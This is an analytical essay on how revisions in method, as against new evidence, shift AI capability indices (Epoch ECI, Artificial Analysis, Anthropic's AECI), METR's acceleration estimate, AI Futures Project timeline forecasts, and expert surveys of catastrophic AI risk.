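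Epoch AI has also switched from scoring each configuration of a model separately to using the model's best result across settings, according to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates Capability Index with stronger benchmarking method*. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort was fixed at 150, but in the current method no setting is specified for GPT-5. If 150 now stands for GPT-5's best results, newer models score somewhat lower than they would have in the first release of the index.

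People also bet on this index in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which divides most of the possible scores into five-point bands. In one copy, the most likely band, 170–175, has a 28% chance. The market uses the official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has revised its method, but the person resolving it may make adjustments if the meaning of the scores has changed. A three-point rescaling, as in the example, could easily change which band wins.

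### An average that comes in versions

The Artificial Analysis index does not estimate how difficult its tests are. If its makers replace tests that carry 30% of the weight with ones on which a model scores 20 points lower, the model's index falls by 6 points.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions in 2026 alone, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. The largest single step after January was from the 4.3 series to 5.0, in October:

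| Test | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 10% | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 10% | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and invented answers) | 15% | 15%, new version |
| CritPt (physics research) | 10% | 10%, hard part of a new version |
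| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond |
| GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 25% | removed |
| FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science | not included | 30% |

Tests that stayed the same make up only 35% of version 5.0. The change since earlier in the year is even larger, because Artificial Analysis released some of the changes it had planned for version 5 early, in September, as versions 4.2 and 4.3. No test in version 5.0 is identical to a test in version 4.0.

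The index had also come to measure something different. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 replaced three well-known academic-style tests with tasks closer to paid work, and later versions moved further toward such tasks.

Artificial Analysis sometimes rescores old models. For version 5.0.1, it regraded all models on CritPt after the test's creators made the grading more robust. When it switched to new grading models in August, it reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings. Regrading requires only the old answers, but scoring an old model on a new test requires running the model again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

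Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable unless the same models have scores on both. On 7 June 2026, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* listed Claude Opus 4.8 in first place with 61.4. In August, Claude Opus 5 was first with 63. The difference between these scores does not show how much better Opus 5 was, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1, with harder tasks and different weights, between the two dates. That comparison requires Opus 4.8's score on the August version. Raschka, whose website has a gallery of AI models with their index scores, records the date of each data download for this reason and checks the index version before updating.

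Version numbers at least show where there is a break in the Artificial Analysis scores. The ECI avoids such breaks, but its scores can drift, and the score alone doesn't show this. A saved ECI score therefore needs a date, just as an Artificial Analysis score needs a version number.

### Anthropic's version of the Epoch index

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that reports the new model's test results). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with ECI scores.

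Anthropic uses the AECI to check whether its progress is speeding up. It plots the scores of its best models against time, picks a breakpoint, fits one line before it and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, had proposed a similar test. Epoch AI considers a single breakpoint a simplification, because real accelerations may be more gradual.

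The ratio of growth after the breakpoint to growth before it depends heavily on which model is chosen as the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind Anthropic's April chart. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The second result mostly reflects a single jump, from Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos Preview in April.

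Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score imprecise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspected that the AECI gives a lot of weight to autonomous programming tasks. If so, an acceleration in the AECI could partly reflect what Anthropic has focused on.

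In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3. At 15.5 points a year, that interval covers about seven months of progress. Anthropic refits the whole index for each report, so old scores shift, though by much less than the error bars. Although 162.1 was Anthropic's highest score so far, the company did not count Opus 5 as a frontier model when calculating the slope ratio, because the score was statistically indistinguishable from the 161.3 of Claude Mythos 5. With so few models on the trend line, the rule for including them matters a lot.

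### From 1.7 to 1.9

METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used the AECI with a larger set of models and put growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times.

According to METR, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the increase of 0.2 came from including new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the same reason. On this account, the unreleased models explain the whole increase, but a refit of the index may also have contributed a little. Anthropic could check this by calculating the ratio on the latest fit with and without the unreleased models.

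The addition brings in new evidence and also changes the method. According to The Indian Express, three of the models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Their scores give outsiders information they had no other way to get about what Anthropic could build in those months. In the notation F(m, e), the scores are part of e, while the decision to count models that customers can't use is part of m and could have been made earlier.

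Some of this evidence was not new to Anthropic. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Most of the increase is probably evidential, because the added models extend the trend with more recent results. But one methodological effect could be as large. An unreleased model has no release date, so analysts have to plot it by another date, such as the end of training. If they used release dates for the older models, the newest points would be too early by comparison, and recent growth would look too fast. If growth is measured along a straight line from the first model to the last over one year, dating the last model between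 five and six weeks too early would turn a ratio of 1.7 into 1.9. METR may well have avoided this, for instance by using the same kind of date for every model, but readers of a ratio that mixes released and unreleased models need to know which kind of date it uses.

The increase is small compared with the uncertainty. The old value of 1.7 is within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more across the methods METR tried. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that share.

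METR also gave reasons why the ratio might mislead. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The estimate could also be too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He also promised a report in which Anthropic analyzes its own pace. If that report counts only released models, its ratio could be lower than METR's even if Anthropic's progress hasn't slowed.

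## Rebuilt timelines models

METR's time horizons and Anthropic's capability scores measure what AI can do now. Since 2025, the AI Futures Project has built and repeatedly changed a series of quantitative models that turn such measurements into forecast dates. It usually publishes the model's output and the authors' all-things-considered forecasts, so we can follow the two separately.

### April 2025: two models behind AI 2027

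The project released two models with its scenario, both of which forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder.

The "time horizon extension" model extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for that milestone. The "benchmarks and gaps" model first estimated when AI would reach a ceiling on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. It then added time for each remaining gap between solving those problems and doing real engineering, such as working in large codebases. Both models also accounted for AI speeding up AI research.

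With Lifland's parameters, the medians were 2027 and 2028. His own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be flawed or missing something, and because AI Futures Project had other rules of thumb that pointed to later dates. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch used the same equations with their own parameter values and got 2032, four or five years later than the medians with Lifland's parameters.

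The time horizon model's forecast depended heavily on whether the time horizon would grow exponentially or "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to do 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills to do 1,000-year tasks. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability. With all parameters at their medians, the model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential.

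Suppose the next doubling takes five months. The table compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10% at each step.

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 15 | 75 months | 40 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 50 months |

Making the target about a thousand times longer takes ten extra doublings, which add more than four years in the first column and less than one in the second. On the superexponential curve, AI's current ability and the milestone's difficulty hardly affect the date, because the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months regardless. The date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%, and a few years of data can't determine the 10%.

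### Summer 2025: a critique and a correction

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of both models, objecting mainly that the superexponential curve had no empirical support and that its exact shape was arbitrary. Another objection was that the authors had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment instead of using the curve they had fitted to the scores.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, withdrew one of his arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that the RE-Bench dates didn't fit well with the time horizon trend. He also apologized for a graph the authors had shared on social media that didn't represent a typical run of the model, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But he defended including factors that nobody has data on, because some of them matter a lot, even though leaving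 them out would have made the model easier to test. He still thought the model was the least bad timelines model anyone had published.

The critique probably gets too much credit for the later dates. Lifland had posted a revised model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, before the critique appeared, though he had not announced it. Large parts of the critique were about the original version. Lifland later added that changes made in response to the critique might move his median significantly.

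In July, Lifland's AGI median moved from 2031 to 2033. His reasons were corrections to the model and "downlift", a reference to a METR experiment from that month in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools. He didn't say how much of the change came from the corrected method and how much from the new evidence. The model's medians had also moved by two years, but Lifland gave the model only part of the weight in his forecast, so the corrections alone should have moved his median by less than two years.

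### December 2025: the AI Futures Model

The project then replaced both models with a single one, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes in three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's trend until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so it grows more slowly if the supply of chips or researchers does.
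2. **Automating research taste.** This is skill at choosing research directions and experiments. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

With Lifland's parameters at their medians, the new model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old time horizon model and just over three years later than the exponential version. The authors focused on the five-year difference, because the new model's median case is also superexponential, and estimated what had caused it. The last column of the table classifies their reasons as method or evidence.

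| Cause | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values, mainly for the time horizon trend | about 1 year | 0.6 years from slower growth than expected in 80% horizons (evidence), the rest unclear |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years | Method |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year | Unclear |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | about 1 year | Method |

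At least three of the five years come from changes in method, and only 0.6 clearly come from new evidence. The AI Futures Project agrees that improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did. Even the 0.6 years depend on the choice of statistic. The calculation used only 80% horizons, so it left out the strong 50% horizon result that Claude Opus 4.5 had just achieved.

Part of the two-year item was a mistake. The old model assumed that if AI doubled a research team's output, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help lasted, which ignores diminishing returns. Suppose a company's research effort doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles it once more. In the old model, the company makes eight years of progress in the next four years and keeps pulling ahead. With diminishing returns, the extra effort uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the company's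 lead over its original path levels off at one year, the time it would have needed to double its effort without AI.

The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI systems between today's and a superhuman coder. About half of the difference between the old and new estimates came from a bug in the old model, and the rest came from the new model's more pessimistic interpolation.

Progress after coding automation is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improves, although doublings still get faster in 38% of the runs.

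### How the authors adjusted the December output

Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved this to mid 2032 for his all-things-considered forecast, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April, from December 2028 to 2030 for a superhuman coder, and was glad he had.

Kokotajlo deferred to the model more. His intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he had moved his forecast later, mainly because of the model. He kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

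He also tested the choice between the two growth curves. With purely exponential growth and his other parameters unchanged, the forecast for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, which was as large a shift as rebuilding the whole model had caused. If the horizon doubled every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, even exponential growth gave 2030.

### April 2026: new data and a lower bar

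In April Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. (Lifland's December post had said mid 2032, so anyone who took the starting point from there would calculate a larger shift.) AI Futures Project listed four changes to the model's inputs:

| Stated change | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Switch to METR's new task suite, TH1.1 | Method, at METR |
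| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence |
| Shorter current doubling time: from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Both |
| Kokotajlo's 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder: from 3 years to 1 | Judgment, prompted by evidence |

The third change probably mattered most. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour and doubles at a constant rate. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 69 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months and about 50 months with a doubling time of 4 months. Lowering the requirement to one working year then saves another six months. In the real model, doublings get faster, so both effects would be smaller, but the doubling time would still matter more.

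METR's change of tasks had cut its doubling time for models since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, almost exactly the revision that Kokotajlo and Lifland made. But the old tasks had already given 3.6 months for models since 2024, and the newest models continued that faster trend. A forecaster could therefore have justified a four-month doubling time without seeing TH1.1. The new tasks may have led Kokotajlo and Lifland to accept a trend that was already visible.

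Opus 4.6 also influenced Kokotajlo's forecast in three ways. Its measured horizon was one of the new data points, it supported the shorter doubling time, and it impressed him enough that he lowered the requirement. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they may count one model's success more than once. METR's confidence interval for that model was also extremely wide.

The authors also had reasons from outside the model. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and researchers at AI companies were standing by their predictions of early automation. This is real evidence, but the update doesn't separate its effect on the forecast from that of the new parameters.

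### August 2026: similar dates from a different model

By August the authors thought time horizons were a poor basis for the forecast, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate when coding would be automated. One uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

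The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and d the doubling time,

waiting time = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time of the forecast, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates imply an Automated Coder in May 2028.

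The required value is less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons, which is partly why AI Futures Project prefers uplift, but today's value is much more uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. The table shows the date that results from changing one input and keeping Kokotajlo's values for the other two.

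| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 (Anthropic's employees) | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds only four months, but the available measurements of today's uplift give dates more than two and a half years apart.

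Each author weighted the three methods, and the model combined the resulting distributions. In Lifland and colleagues' all-things-considered forecasts, the median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, who was new to the forecast. Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. The update described the dates as not much changed, but seven months is a sizable revision for an event that Kokotajlo had expected in roughly two years.

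Some of the other changes behind the new dates moved them later, and some moved them earlier. The project fixed an approximation in the code that had ignored the help AI was already giving to AI research. The approximation had made the Automated Coder arrive too soon, so the fix moved its date later. The model also began to simulate the training needed to turn a software improvement into a better AI, which slowed progress after coding automation. Lifland raised two parameters for research taste because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which moved the dates earlier. Assuming no slowdown should also have moved the dates earlier for any author who had previously allowed for one.

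So some changes did offset each other, but nobody can say from the published numbers whether they were large.

AI Futures Project found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and this made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the three methods share most of the model, including its projections of compute and research staff, and the same people chose the parameters for each. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his. The agreement would be better evidence if a different group had set the parameters for each method.

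The authors also departed from the combined output by different amounts. Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder date only one month earlier. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and reduced its probabilities from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035.

### November 2026: what changed in three months

In November the forecasts moved much earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone, which follows if AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9-fold pace.

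They calculated dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup of software research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
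| Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid 2028 |

The AI Futures Model still had the same equations and parameter ranges, and its new headline milestone was harder to reach than the old one, so neither can explain why the forecast dates moved earlier. The change was mostly a response to evidence, unlike the five-year delay in December.

The authors still used judgment to decide how strongly to respond. Keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate treats that estimate as certain, and those runs had a probability of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3 times, even before subtracting the part that AI didn't cause.

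Suppose the true AI speedup is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2. If METR's findings are five times as likely in the first case, the probability of 1.7 rises to 17%. They would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Anyone who trusts the August model should therefore have made a much more cautious forecast than the filtered runs give. The forecasters evidently concluded that the model was wrong, which is a reasonable response to such a surprise, but it is also a reason to put less trust in the runs the model produces under extreme conditions.

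The filter also attributes the speedup to AI skill, even if something else caused part of it. In the median run that matches the 1.7-fold speedup, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the authors also required only a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution had to grow more slowly than in most of the runs that matched only the November speedup.

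Tadepalli proposes such a cause, faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but it did not rule out growth in experiment compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute. In one model that Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution stays the same. The AI Futures Model includes experiment compute, but in August the project had not updated its compute projections since the previous December. If it used the same projections in November, unusually rapid growth in compute could not show up in the filtered runs.

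Tadepalli also doubts the high uplift reports from Anthropic's staff. In the same model, researchers who worked seven times as fast with frontier AI would rather lose 98% of their colleagues than lose access to it. The median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The surveys asked about different comparisons at different companies, so Anthropic's staff could still be right. The gap shows how much the wording of an uplift question might affect any forecast built on the answers.

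The forecasters tried to find out why their model had assigned so little probability to the speedup, but reached no firm conclusion. Their November forecasts therefore rest more on METR's evidence and simple extrapolations than on a repaired model.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used similar reasoning to argue that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Six years earlier, Cotra had written one of the best-known timelines models, which gave a median of 2050.

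Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It used the human brain as a guide, then forecast when someone could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Its estimates of the computation needed spanned about 17 orders of magnitude. The lowest was based on the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest on the computation of all animal brains over evolution. Cotra weighted the estimates by judgment, and because they were so far apart, the forecast date depended largely on her weights.

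In August 2022 she published a new forecast for transformative AI, with a median of 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. These numbers were her personal forecast rather than a new run of the model, though in 2020 her forecast and the model's output had been close.

She had changed the question by adopting a more specific and somewhat easier milestone, AI that could automate AI research. She also changed two of the model's inputs, correcting her estimate of how much computation a dollar buys and giving a higher probability that training on short tasks would be enough. Her reasons also included new evidence that larger AI systems had kept improving, in some areas surprisingly fast. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from the easier milestone rather than from AI progress between 2020 and 2022.

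The update to a later model in the same tradition comes closer to reflecting new evidence alone. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added the effect of AI on AI research to Cotra's approach, originally gave a date of 2040 for AGI. According to AI Futures Project, updating it with newer data on compute and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations stay the same, so most of that shift of roughly a decade comes from the newer data.

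### When judgment sets the parameters

Cotra's weights and the AI Futures Project's growth curve each had a large effect on the forecast date, and no available measurement could settle either one. A model that depends on such inputs mostly converts its author's opinions about them into an opinion about the date. This can still be useful, because people may have better intuitions about how much AI helps a programmer today than about when AI will replace all programmers. But the date is then a weak independent check on the author's beliefs, especially if the author sees it before settling on the inputs.

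Writing the model down nevertheless made the revisions easier to examine. titotal could find errors because the assumptions were public, and the authors could trace two years of the December delay to how they had modeled AI's effect on research. In 2024, by contrast, Lifland had moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines, and he no longer remembers his other reasons.

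The all-things-considered adjustments are harder to assess because they have no equations. Lifland added time to the output in April 2025, and by December he thought he had been right to do so. In August 2026 he again added time to allow for unknown mistakes, but three months later METR published a report suggesting that the model had been too slow even without the extra time.

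## Estimates of catastrophic risk

Anyone can check a forecast date once it has passed, but a risk estimate is much harder to check. Suppose one group puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%. If humanity survives the century, the result will hardly favor either group, since they gave that outcome 97% and 99.6%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. People who revise such an estimate therefore get almost no feedback on whether they improved it. Forecasters also define the disaster differently and often don't say which precautions they expect.

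### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

AI Impacts has asked researchers several questions about the worst outcomes. The table shows Grace and colleagues' results for 2022 and 2023. Each respondent saw at most one of the first three questions. For the last question in the table, respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

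| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

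Respondents gave higher probabilities for extinction from loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general. The estimates for loss of control should be lower, because it is only one way AI could cause extinction (deliberate misuse is another). With samples this large, chance would rarely produce the 3.2-point gap between the 2023 means. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine.

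On identical wording, neither the loss-of-control mean nor the general mean moved by more than about one point between 2022 and 2023, which is within sampling error. Only the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell clearly. The median for those outcomes was also 5% in the 2016 survey, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Comparing the 2022 loss-of-control median with the 2023 general median would make the risk appear to have halved, but those medians come from different questions.

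In the same surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This is compatible with a steady risk estimate because the risk questions asked in both years had no deadline, so respondents could expect a disaster sooner without thinking it more likely to ever happen.

An estimate of the risk by a fixed date is sensitive to AI timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a forecaster accepts both numbers and considers only those two scenarios. If the forecaster's probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 50%, perhaps after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, their estimate of the overall risk rises from 4% to 6%. This is evidential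 change, but the new evidence is about the speed of AI progress, not about how dangerous AI is at a given speed.

The severity of the outcome can affect an estimate more than the wording or the deadline. A post by Hadshar and the institute describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and debated threats to humanity. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the main results in episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) of the 80,000 Hours podcast. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years, the medians by 2100 were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. For extinction they were 6% and 1%. Changing the outcome from catastrophe to extinction therefore cuts the superforecasters' median to a ninth and widens the gap between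 the groups from about twofold to sixfold.

The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. In 2026 the median superforecaster on the institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe by the same year a probability of 2.4%, as the blogger Robins (2026) notes in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. The second number is six times the first, but the difference may not reflect a trend, because the second number is for a catastrophe that most people would survive. Robins adds that the superforecasters' estimates have risen since earlier waves of the panel, which is a much better reason to think they have become more worried.

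Even careful authors can confuse estimates of different outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus forecasters put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. It then presents the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 points, as another probability of extinction by 2100. But Ord's estimate covers the next 100 years and refers to existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent global dictatorship would count even if billions of people lived under it. The difference between 10 points and 3 therefore can't show that people have come to see AI as safer. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the keeper of a database of such estimates warns that most of them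 aren't directly comparable.

People who disagree sharply about AI risk this century can give much closer estimates when the question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were skeptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it discussed their reasons. The skeptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. For the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including major declines in population and very low well-being, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

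### Means, medians and round numbers

Risk estimates are usually skewed, with many small numbers and a few very large ones. If nine people answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%, for example, the median is 3% and the mean is 18%.

The mean and the median are also sensitive to changes in different people's estimates. If the person at 90% comes down to 45%, the mean falls to 13% and the median stays at 3%. If the people at 2% and 3% both go up to 5% instead, the median rises to 5% and the mean rises by only half a point. Whether the group appears to have become more or less worried may therefore depend entirely on which average is reported.

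In the 2023 survey, the mean answer to the general extinction question was more than three times the median. The median better describes a typical researcher's view, but the mean is more useful to someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, because it takes into account the high estimates of the minority who consider disaster probable.

Respondents tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can also stay the same while opinions shift, then change suddenly. In 2023, the median for loss of control was 10%, with 51.4% of 661 respondents answering 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%.

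The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, even though the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If slightly more than half had answered 10% or more in 2022, the median that year would have been 10%, and the 2023 headline would have been that researchers' fears had halved.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of method on a risk estimate comes from the tournament's companion survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to give probabilities as percentages. Their median estimates for the period to 2100 were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the answers of the superforecasters and the experts.

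The researchers then gave people from the same sample a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including tails in a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median for extinction by 2100 | Percentage | "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
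| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The typical respondent's estimate of the risk of extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% on the first form to about 1 in 30 million on the second. The second estimate makes extinction by AI a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier answer.

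The design changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. In a follow-up that left out the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. The format probably also matters on its own, because psychologists have found that the response scale has large effects on estimates of everyday hazards.

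When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller, because superforecasters practice with probabilities and many experts already had a number in mind. Grace and colleagues also note that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, so reminding researchers of other rare events seems unlikely to lower their answers radically. But an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the experts' 3% fell by even a factor of ten on the other form, the change would be bigger than any revision in the AI Impacts series.

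A survey can cause a milder version of the problem without anyone noticing. For example, an online slider that moves in whole percentage points can't record 0.38%, so a respondent with that estimate has to choose 0% or 1%.

### Experts and superforecasters

The tournament recorded forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at the start, when participants answered in private, and again after months of debate.

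| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

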